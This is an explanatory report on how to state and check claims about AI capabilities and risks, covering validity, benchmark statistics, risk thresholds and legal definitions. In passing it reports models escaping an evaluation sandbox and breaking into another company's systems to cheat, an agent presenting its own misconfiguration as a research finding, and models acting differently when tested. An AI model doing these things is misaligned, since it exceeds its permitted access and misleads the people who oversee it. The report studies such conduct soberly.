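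The day after Trump signed the order, Governor Gavin Newsom declared that California would go on using "AI", but the state may still have to deal with the federal definition. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the act's terms, to align them with any definition in federal law, as far as that is consistent with the act's purposes. A federal definition broad enough to include spam filters would not be consistent with those purposes, but one limited to the most capable systems might well be.

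## Stating what a system can do

A hospital that is thinking of buying a model needs to know what the model can do. It usually has a test score and the seller's account of what the score means. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Stanford University, sets out a three-step check for such cases. The buyer works out exactly what the seller is claiming, finds out what was tested, and asks whether the two match.

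### Matching the claim to the test

It helps to decide first whether a claim is about something people can measure directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call a directly measurable thing, such as accuracy at arithmetic, a criterion, and an abstract quality, such as intelligence, a construct. A high mark in arithmetic strongly supports the claim that a model can replace a calculator, which is about a criterion, but hardly supports the claim that the model is intelligent, which is about a construct.

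Validity is therefore the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation of a score, not a property of the test itself. The same score can support a modest claim but not a bold one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), the longer paper behind the brief, distinguishes five kinds of validity. A driving test illustrates all of them.

- Content validity is about coverage. A test that never asks the learner to reverse leaves out part of driving.
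- Criterion validity is about agreement with a standard that people already trust. If drivers who pass have no fewer accidents than drivers who fail, the test lacks it.
- Construct validity is about whether the test measures the intended ability and not something else. A learner who has memorised the examiner's route may pass without driving well.
- External validity is about whether the result holds in other conditions. A pass in a quiet town in July is weak evidence about icy roads.
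- Consequential validity is about what happens when people use the scores. Instructors may start teaching only what examiners check, or the test may put some groups at an unfair disadvantage.

Which kinds of validity need the most work depends on the claim. The tester's model got into eleven of twenty practice networks. If she claims only that it can get into networks like those, she needs to show that the twenty are a fair selection and that the result would hold outside her laboratory. If she claims that it can get into hospital networks, she also needs evidence of criterion validity, meaning that success on practice networks predicts success on hospital ones. If she calls the model an expert hacker, she needs to establish construct validity, which is usually the hardest kind. She has to explain what expertise in hacking consists of and show that her exercise measures it and not just familiarity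 with a few well-known flaws.

### Three claims from one science test

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by experts. Even people with PhDs answer 65 per cent of them correctly. Some developers have cited high scores on it as evidence of graduate-level reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues examine three claims that people base on such scores.

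The most modest claim is that a model can accurately answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. GPQA largely supports this. Experts chose the questions and do much better on them than non-experts, which suggests that the questions test specialised knowledge, though some topics may be missing. The group's two publications differ on external validity. In the brief, they write that GPQA results carry over to other graduate-level assessments, but in the paper, Salaudeen and colleagues call this unverified without a comparison with other multiple-choice science tests. The more cautious position seems right, because the claim covers questions of this kind in general, not only these 448.

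A bolder claim is that the model can answer specialist questions across the sciences. This needs more evidence than GPQA provides, since the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering. GPQA is also multiple-choice, so a model can sometimes find the right answer by ruling out the wrong ones. A chemist whose experiment has failed doesn't get a list of possible reasons to choose from. Open-ended questions in more fields would provide some of the missing evidence.

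GPQA gives very little support to the boldest claim, that the model has general reasoning abilities that carry over beyond any human specialism. To support that claim, Salaudeen and colleagues would want a test that covers several types of reasoning, agrees with established reasoning tests, and predicts performance on tasks outside science, such as logical puzzles or philosophical arguments. They suggest comparing GPQA scores with results in real graduate exams. Until someone has done such work, a developer whose model scores above 65 per cent can say only that it outscores PhDs on GPQA, which isn't enough to show that it does science better than scientists.

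The model and its score are the same in all three cases. Other evidence may still support a claim that GPQA doesn't. Solving open problems in mathematics is much better evidence of reasoning than any multiple-choice score, and a developer who wants to make the bold claim should cite that instead.

A further difficulty for claims about constructs is that AI research, according to Salaudeen and colleagues, still lacks an explicit map of how abstract abilities relate to each other and to things people can observe. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called such a map a "nomological network" and proposed that an abstract ability gets its meaning from its place in one. If reasoning is a single ability in language models, for example, models that do better at science questions should also do better at logical puzzles, though not necessarily at spelling. *Establishing Construct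 Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues for building such a map, but concedes that this will be hard for something as complex as reasoning. In the meantime, writers should replace "reasons like a graduate" with "answers graduate science questions" where they can.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses only construct, content and external validity to reach a verdict on a claim. It classes a claim as speculative if the evidence on any of the three is insufficient. Only a claim with reasonable evidence on most of them can count as highly plausible or highly implausible. As with the lowest-score rule for rating AGI, strong evidence on one kind of validity can't make up for weak evidence on another. By this standard, the claim that GPQA shows general reasoning is speculative.

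### Why "can" and "cannot" need different evidence

A success is stronger evidence about what a system can do than a failure, unless the success came from luck. Luck matters much more in multiple-choice tests, where a model that guesses will get about a quarter of four-option questions right, than in network break-ins, where random typing is very unlikely to get through a firewall.

A failed test is stronger evidence that a system can't do a task if the testers tried hard to help it succeed. In February, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to get the best available agents to do three tasks from his organisation's work, and they failed all three. But he spent only 30 to 60 minutes on each, and wrote in *How close is AI to taking my job* that he could have done much more to improve their performance. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and *Assessing the Empirical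 Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* checks whether each study looked for this.

Numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose the tester's model gets into a certain network on 2 per cent of its attempts. It fails on the other 98 per cent, so if the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 100 times in a row is 0.98^100, or about 0.13. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

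1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

Now suppose that she tries another model 60 times and it never gets in. Its true success rate, *p*, might still be above zero. To find the highest rate that fits the result at 95 per cent confidence, she looks for the rate at which 60 straight failures would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The model could therefore have a true success rate of about 5 per cent. A shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials. The table below applies both calculations to three success rates.

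| True success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | Straight failures needed to rule this rate out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | 149 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 59 |

The 87 per cent figure matters when one success is enough, failures have little consequence, and someone can recognise a success. These conditions hold for a criminal who can attack a network all night without setting off an alarm, and for a mathematician with a program that checks proofs. If the network locks intruders out after three failures, the criminal's chance of getting in falls to about 6 per cent. The 87 per cent figure is irrelevant to tasks that must go right every time.

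After 60 straight failures, the tester can say that the model probably succeeds less than 5 per cent of the time under her conditions. She can't say that it is harmless in the hands of someone with 100 attempts, because a true success rate just under 5 per cent would make that person almost certain to succeed at least once. To be 95 per cent confident that the person has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in 100 attempts, she would need about 5,800 straight failures. Failures with a bad prompt, however many, also don't show how the model would do with a good one. A claim that a model "cannot" do something therefore has to state how many times the testers tried and how much effort they put into getting it to succeed.

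Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, independently of the others. This is often untrue in practice. A model that succeeds on 2 per cent of attempts across fifty networks may have a 2 per cent chance at each one, in which case 100 attempts at any given network would probably succeed at least once. But it may instead always get into one network and never into the other forty-nine, and then extra attempts would change nothing. The average is the same in both cases, so testers need to report the results for each task.

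The same problem affects claims about reliability. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) cites OpenAI's figure that Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test on real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five independent attempts. Its success rate on a single attempt must then be between 62.5 per cent, if it always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, and 91 per cent, if every question were equally hard.

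### What a complete claim contains

There are many recommendations on how to report tests of AI. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) extracted 730 separate items from 52 studies, without covering the newer field of testing AI agents. A press release can't include 730 items, but a reader can judge most capability claims from eight.

1. The model and version, with its reasoning setting, which controls how much computation it spends on an answer.
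2. The tools and other software that the testers gave it.
3. The number of attempts, and whether the score counts one success, the average or success every time.
4. The cost. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from simulated office projects that take several weeks, costs ranged from about $0.04 to over $31 per task, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.
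5. The comparison group, such as specialists, typical adults or another model.
6. The success rate and the scoring rule. On AA-Briefcase, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the marking criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks.
7. The realism of the tasks. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three tests of paid digital work and found the tasks well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.
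8. Who ran the test, and whether they had a stake in the result.

Salaudeen and colleagues propose requiring developers to state, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare, which capability claims their tests are meant to support and why the tests are valid evidence. Inspectors would then have specific claims to check, though developers might respond by making very modest claims to inspectors and bolder ones in advertisements.

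The list is easiest to apply to a real headline. In November 2026 IBTimes UK announced that OpenAI was claiming its new model "Beats Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the Cost". The article contains most of the missing conditions, and the Polish technology site behind Tabletowo's *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami* gives the scores and prices. A fuller version would be:

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, scored 78.3 per cent, with partial credit, on the 122 multi-step professional tasks in the Agents' Last Exam benchmark, at about $2.89 per task. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, scored 72.8 per cent on 113 of those tasks, at about $60.05 per task. These results don't show how either model compares with a human professional.

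A buyer would still need to ask which tools each model had and how many attempts it got.

The nine missing tasks do not affect the ranking. The benchmark's leaderboard excluded them from Fable's score because those runs used a fallback model. If tasks count equally, Fable would have scored 67.4 per cent on the full set with zero on all nine, and 74.8 per cent with full marks on them. Astra would still lead by between 3.5 and 10.9 points.

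The price comparison is weaker. It compares Fable at its most expensive setting with Astra at a different setting, and a cheaper setting of Fable might have scored nearly as well. The 5 per cent figure is also the most favourable to Astra of the six that can be calculated from Tabletowo's table. On the other five benchmarks, Astra cost between 11 and 18 per cent as much as Fable. Astra scored higher on four of the six benchmarks, and Fable scored higher on the two that test modifying code and making 3D parts from drawings. A fair summary of the table would have been that Astra usually beats Fable at less than a fifth of the cost, which is still impressive.

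Relative figures need similar care. OpenAI correctly said that Astra passed a set of legal assignments at more than twice Fable's rate. Astra passed 15 per cent and Fable 7.2 per cent, so Astra still failed about six assignments in seven.

### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models eleven such tasks in October 2026. Epoch judged the output by the standard it applies to employees, and scored each model by the share of items on the marking scheme that its work satisfied. A score of 100 per cent would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged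 65 per cent.

Epoch repeated the trials in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that again none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Yet the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 had scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026), and *AI #195*, by the blogger Zvi, reports that Astra matched it.

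The October results had the opposite mismatch. GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on the index, ahead of Fable 5.1, but Astra and Fable did equally well at Epoch's work.

The index may well separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to choosing between the best two. When the models in a comparison all have similar scores, even a good measure is poor at predicting which will do better, a problem psychologists call restricted range. The 17-point gap is also uncertain. If the November round also had eleven tasks, the gap would amount to less than two tasks' worth of marks, so a couple of unusual tasks could account for most of it. The results also reflect the tastes of a single employer, Epoch.

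Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a system's benchmark results can differ from its ability to do useful work. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the benchmark. Epoch's tasks require judgement about what matters. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch's style, produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

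A score of 65 per cent also doesn't mean that the models are 65 per cent of the way to doing the work. They may have satisfied the easy items, and Epoch would have rejected or revised their work on every task if an employee had handed it in. But Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing such tasks keeps the average down and leaves out some of the work that AI has already taken over.

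If two models tie on an index, the hospital choosing between them has a reason to try both on its own discharge letters and rotas.

### Errors in both directions

Tabletowo's article is a recent example of overstatement. Its headline says that OpenAI has regained the lead, and a subheading says that the tests leave no doubt. But Fable 5.2 won two of the six benchmarks in the article's table and was well ahead in Epoch's trials. The scores are useful evidence about six kinds of task, but a claim to lead overall needs evidence from a wider range, including tasks that nobody designed to be easy to mark.

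Claims that understate what AI can do often rely on results that were accurate when published but are now out of date. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on six of them (2.5 per cent). Jones (2025), in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, wrote that AI couldn't replace people at work "if it tried". About eight months later, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 38 (15.8 per cent), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 per cent.

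Part of that rise may have come from better elicitation, because the Center also gave the newer models stronger supporting software. If so, the original 2.5 per cent understated what AI could do even at the time. In November 2026, a reader commenting on Hong and colleagues' article still quoted this outdated figure as the best agent's result. The newer figure will also become outdated, since Anthropic has released better models than Fable 5.

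A model can also improve without refuting an earlier finding about its limits. In July 2026 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported "little evidence of AI learning from experience" in a test where models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Epoch AI has since found that the best models, beginning with GPT-6 Astra, play better on average than the median human and occasionally as well as top players. The claim that AI is bad at the game is now out of date, but a high score doesn't show that practice helped. In each series, a model plays eight practice games and then two that count, and its main score is the better of those two. A model that was already strong in its first practice game would do well without learning anything. To show that a model learned, a tester would have to compare its early games with its late ones.

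## Stating what could go wrong

To warn a hospital about the model that got into eleven of her practice networks, the model tester has to add facts about criminals, filters and backups that she could not learn by testing the model.

### The parts of a risk claim

Suppose she warns, as in the earlier example, that there is a one-in-fifty chance that a criminal gang will use the model to shut down the hospital's computers in the coming year. A complete claim of this kind has nine parts.

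| Part | In the hospital example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm | A criminal gang | Police and insurers' records |
| Capability used | Breaking into networks | The eleven practice networks |
| Intent or tendency | The gang wants a ransom | Past attacks on hospitals |
| Safeguards | The developer's filters, the hospital's backups | Attempts to get round the filters, a trial run of the backups |
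| Outcome | The computers stop working | Earlier shutdowns elsewhere |
| Severity | Hundreds of delayed operations | Records from hospitals that lost their systems |
| Likelihood | One in fifty | An estimate built from the other rows |
| Period | The coming year | None, since the speaker chooses it |
| Baseline without AI | Missing | Attack rates before gangs had such models |

The test result fills one row. The row she left empty, for the risk without AI, also matters because gangs were shutting down hospitals before they had language models. If this hospital would face a one in sixty chance of a shutdown without AI, the model adds only a third of a percentage point, so most of the risk would exist without it.

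When no person intends the harm, a claim about what could go wrong has to name a tendency of the model instead of a person's intent. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to get information that helped them cheat.

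CSIS counts a skill as dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. A model can explain uranium enrichment without supplying a centrifuge, so the explanation helps a novice little and a state that already has the laboratories rather more. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multistage biology work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many finished.

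Even the figure of 4.7 needs a baseline before anyone can use it in a risk claim. If 1 per cent of people could write the protocol unaided, multiplying the odds by 4.7 raises that to about 4.5 per cent, while a baseline of 50 per cent rises to about 82 per cent.

### A worked calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. A thousand people a year attempt a harmful act that has five stages. At each stage, 40 per cent of those who reach it succeed, so the chance of completing all five is 0.4^5, or about 1 per cent. Without AI, about ten people succeed each year.

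A new model helps with one stage and raises its success rate from 40 to 48 per cent. The chance of completing all five becomes 0.4^4 × 0.48, or about 1.2 per cent. The model has added 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance, so the expected number of extra successes is:

1,000 × 0.002 = 2 a year

The developer then adds safeguards that stop 90 per cent of the gain:

1,000 × 0.002 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2 a year

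That is one extra success every five years on average. The capability finding does not change, because a tester who switched the safeguards off would still measure 48 per cent on that stage. The expected harm is the number of successes multiplied by the severity of each. If each success kills five people, the safeguards cut the expected extra deaths from ten a year to one.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, produce estimates along these lines. They choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts and estimate the risk without AI. Then they pick indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how a given score would change each part, and combine the answers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a similar model for cyberattacks and add a factor for how the developer releases the model.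 If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), this factor can rise because users can then remove the safeguards.

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra successes a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| 5,000 people attempt the act, with or without the model | 1.0 |
| The model adds 1 percentage point instead of 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Safeguards stop 50% of the gain instead of 90% | 1.0 |
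| Safeguards stop 99% of the gain | 0.02 |
| The model tempts another 200 people to try | 2.2 |

Each of three changes multiplies the risk by five, but only one is a change in capability. The last row is the most surprising, because each newcomer adds a full 1.02 per cent chance of success, while people who would have tried anyway add only their small gain from the model. Filters that block the model's help do little to reduce the risk newcomers add, unless the filters also discourage them from trying.

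Nobody would know these inputs exactly, but experts could give ranges that they expect to contain the true value nine times in ten: 500 to 2,000 attempts, a gain of 0.05 to 0.5 points, and safeguards that let through 2 to 30 per cent of the gain. Multiplying the three lowest values gives 0.005 extra successes a year, and multiplying the three highest gives 3. All three inputs are unlikely to be at the same extreme, so Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each input and records the result. If the inputs here are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, nine in ten results fall between about 0.02 and 0.8 extra successes a year.

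On that scale, about half the variance in the result comes from the safeguards and a little over a third from the model's gain. So a good test of the filters would narrow the estimate more than another round of capability tests.

In August 2026 Anthropic had to revise its view of its safeguards. Its classifiers, which filter out help with biological weapons, had a gap that lasted eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company retroactively worsened its risk rating for that period. The models' abilities had not changed. The actual increase in risk depends on who was using the unfiltered models, and presumably few contractors wanted to make biological weapons.

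### Thresholds on capability and thresholds on risk

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold is a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

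The worked example shows that a model can cross one kind of threshold without crossing the other. Suppose one rule applies when a model adds 0.1 percentage points to a person's chance of success, and another applies when the model causes more than one extra success a year.

| Situation | Capability threshold (0.1 points) | Risk threshold (1 extra success a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | Crossed | Crossed, at 2 |
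| Safeguards stop 90% of the gain | Still crossed | Not crossed, at 0.2 |
| The same safeguards, with 200 newcomers | Still crossed | Crossed again, at 2.2 |

Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are better in principle. These thresholds refer directly to the harm society cares about, and they can use the same unit, such as expected deaths, for cyberattacks and pathogens, so a company can spend its safety budget where it does the most good. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. And a regulator who sets a risk threshold doesn't have to prescribe particular safeguards, which may soon be out of date.

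Someone has to estimate the risk, and Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable. A company that can't change the limit on risk has a reason to lower the estimate instead. Someone also has to decide how much harm to accept for a technology's benefits, and Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to decide.

The case for capability thresholds is mostly practical. Within weeks, testers can measure what a model does, though imperfectly, and a clear result can trigger a quick response. But developers who set these thresholds have tended to ask whether a capability could cause a disaster rather than how likely it is to. As a result, a threshold can be too strict where other barriers would prevent the harm, and thresholds for different dangers can correspond to very different levels of risk.

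Koessler and colleagues recommend, as a compromise, deciding how much risk is acceptable, working back to the capability that would exceed it, and then relying mainly on that capability threshold. Risk estimates would inform the threshold without determining it. In the example, the limit is one extra success a year among a thousand people, so a model without safeguards reaches the threshold when it raises each person's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. With safeguards that stop 90 per cent of the gain, the threshold is 1 percentage point. If twice as many people make attempts, both figures halve. A capability threshold therefore depends on assumptions about the world outside the model, and the developer has to check those as well as the model.

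*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that developers' frameworks still rely mostly on capability. Frontier Model Forum's account of industry practice, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, explains that companies list in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk "in the absence of sufficient safeguards". Saying that a model has crossed such a threshold is therefore a claim about the risk it would pose without those safeguards, a condition that a headline can easily omit.

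OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risks before the release of a model with a "High" capability, and requires safeguards even during development for a "Critical" one. For cyberattacks, the 2025 version defines High by what the model can do, such as automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's 2025 threshold requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which is closer to a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold.

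OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reassess risk after adding safeguards. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) describes how OpenAI's staff assess the remaining risk and its leadership decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy matched capability levels to the safeguards needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps four thresholds, none for cyberattacks. But it treats the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic can't promise to follow alone. It also requires regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards.

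Those reports may include a "marginal risk" argument, which holds that a company's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This argument counts the other companies' models as part of the baseline. In the worked example, a second model that offers the same help as the first adds almost nothing to the two extra successes a year. If each developer includes the other's model in the baseline, both can truthfully say that their own contribution is close to zero, even though there are still two extra successes a year. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging a significant absolute risk even where its marginal contribution is small, and anyone else who makes a marginal claim should do the same.

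Outside review matters because companies write their own risk estimates. In a February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research was "very low". METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that it didn't adequately support that claim, though this doesn't show that the risk was high.

### What "we cannot rule it out" asserts

Developers often announce that they "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability. This means that the tests so far are compatible with the model having the capability. The phrase doesn't indicate how likely that is, and a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say the same.

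Small effects are especially hard to rule out. In the worked example, the model raises the chance of success from 1 to 1.2 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that rise at the usual level of statistical significance, a trial would need about 43,000 people with the model and 43,000 without it. A trial of the one stage alone, where success rises from 40 to 48 per cent, would need about 600 in each group. The laboratory trial, with 153 people, was far too small to exclude an effect of this size. The smaller sample needed for a single stage is a good reason to run what the Frontier Model Forum calls bottleneck assessments, which test the step that experts believe is holding attackers back. Their value depends on the experts choosing the right step.

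A developer can judge that a model is below a threshold without being able to rule out that the model has crossed it. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, the kind of analysis it would have had to produce if the model had crossed the threshold.

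Precautions like this make sense even when the danger is improbable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a dangerous capability. If it does, releasing it without protection would cause an expected $500 million of harm, and filters costing $5 million would prevent 90 per cent of that. The filters would save an average of 0.1 × 0.9 × $500 million, or $45 million, so the developer should install them even though it thinks the model is probably harmless.

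A company can adopt a safeguard as a precaution without having found that its model is dangerous. A journalist who then reports that the company "activated bioweapon protections because its model can build bioweapons" is reporting a finding that the company never made. Some precautions aren't a response to any particular model. When Anthropic put off training its next model until January 2027, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

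A company can declare a threshold met before any of its models has crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated the day before put the company's newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, below the threshold, with some uncertainty.

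Anthropic's policy allows for this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. Including expected doublings makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already over by the time the progress appears in benchmarks. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Zinner notes that the filing didn't identify the future models or specify the size or timing of the acceleration the company expected.

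### "Catastrophic risk" in California and "systemic risk" in Europe

SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

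- it gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a combination of programs if the model didn't materially contribute to it, and risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. The last exclusion in effect compares the risk with a baseline without AI. The definition gives a number for severity but describes likelihood only as "material", and the act doesn't settle whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is material.

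The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk in Article 3 as one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model to the products and services that others build on it. The definition doesn't specify a number of deaths, a sum of money or a probability. It does require a link to capability, so even a very large harm falls outside it if the harm doesn't stem from the abilities of the most advanced models.

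The Code of Practice narrows this down by naming four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The table applies both definitions to a model large and capable enough for both laws to cover.

| Foreseeable event | Catastrophic risk under SB 53? | Systemic risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| The model, acting alone, attacks a power company and does $2 billion of damage | Yes | Probably |
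| A gang directs the same attack step by step | Probably not, because people oversaw it | Probably |
| Fraudsters use the model for a million separate thefts of $3,000 each | No, unless a court treats them as one incident | Possibly |
| The model's manipulation of voters changes an election, and nobody is hurt | No | Possibly |

The gang in the second row closely resembles the one in the tester's warning. Her hospital claim would probably fall outside California's definition for the same reason, no matter how many patients were harmed, even though she might well call it catastrophic.

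California's definition also differs from estimates of yearly harm because of its single-incident rule. Anterola and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the total by 1 per cent would add $5 billion a year, perhaps without causing any single incident that met the definition.

Companies use the same words in other senses. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" there to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and not in any statutory sense. An accident that killed 60 people could be a catastrophe in California's sense but not in Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the Californian and the European category. Readers therefore need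 to check how a company's document defines either word before comparing it with anything else.

### Words for probability

Most risk claims give the likelihood in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Although they had all agreed on the sentence, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

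The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, tries to prevent this with a fixed scale.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Even when they had the scale to consult, readers put "very likely" well below the panel's range for that term and "very unlikely" well above its range. In a later study across 24 countries, readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself gave the range, as in "very likely (greater than 90 per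 cent)", which other writers can easily do too.

The scale is less useful for rare disasters. The tester's one in fifty would count as "very unlikely", but a hospital would want to know about a risk that large. A regulator might ban an activity with a one in 200 chance of disaster and ignore one with a one in a billion chance, yet both count as "exceptionally unlikely". For such events a writer needs numbers, or at least terms that distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million.

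The International AI Safety Report 2026 mostly expresses uncertainty by describing the evidence and the disagreements among experts, without a numerical scale like the climate panel's. For example, it reports that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons. Such statements accurately reflect how little anyone knows, but a minister can't use them to compare that danger with a flood or a pandemic.

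Companies' risk ratings can be misread in a similar way. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news report on the brokerage site Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", but chose the more cautious rating because it had become less certain. Someone who saw only the two labels would conclude that Anthropic thought the danger had grown.

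Reporting the likelihood and the confidence separately, as the climate panel does, would have been clearer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster can predict sun for tomorrow and show how far to trust that prediction by adding that such forecasts are right 19 times in 20. Similarly, a developer could keep its estimate of a risk but say that it now trusts the estimate less.

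### Numbers for events that have never happened

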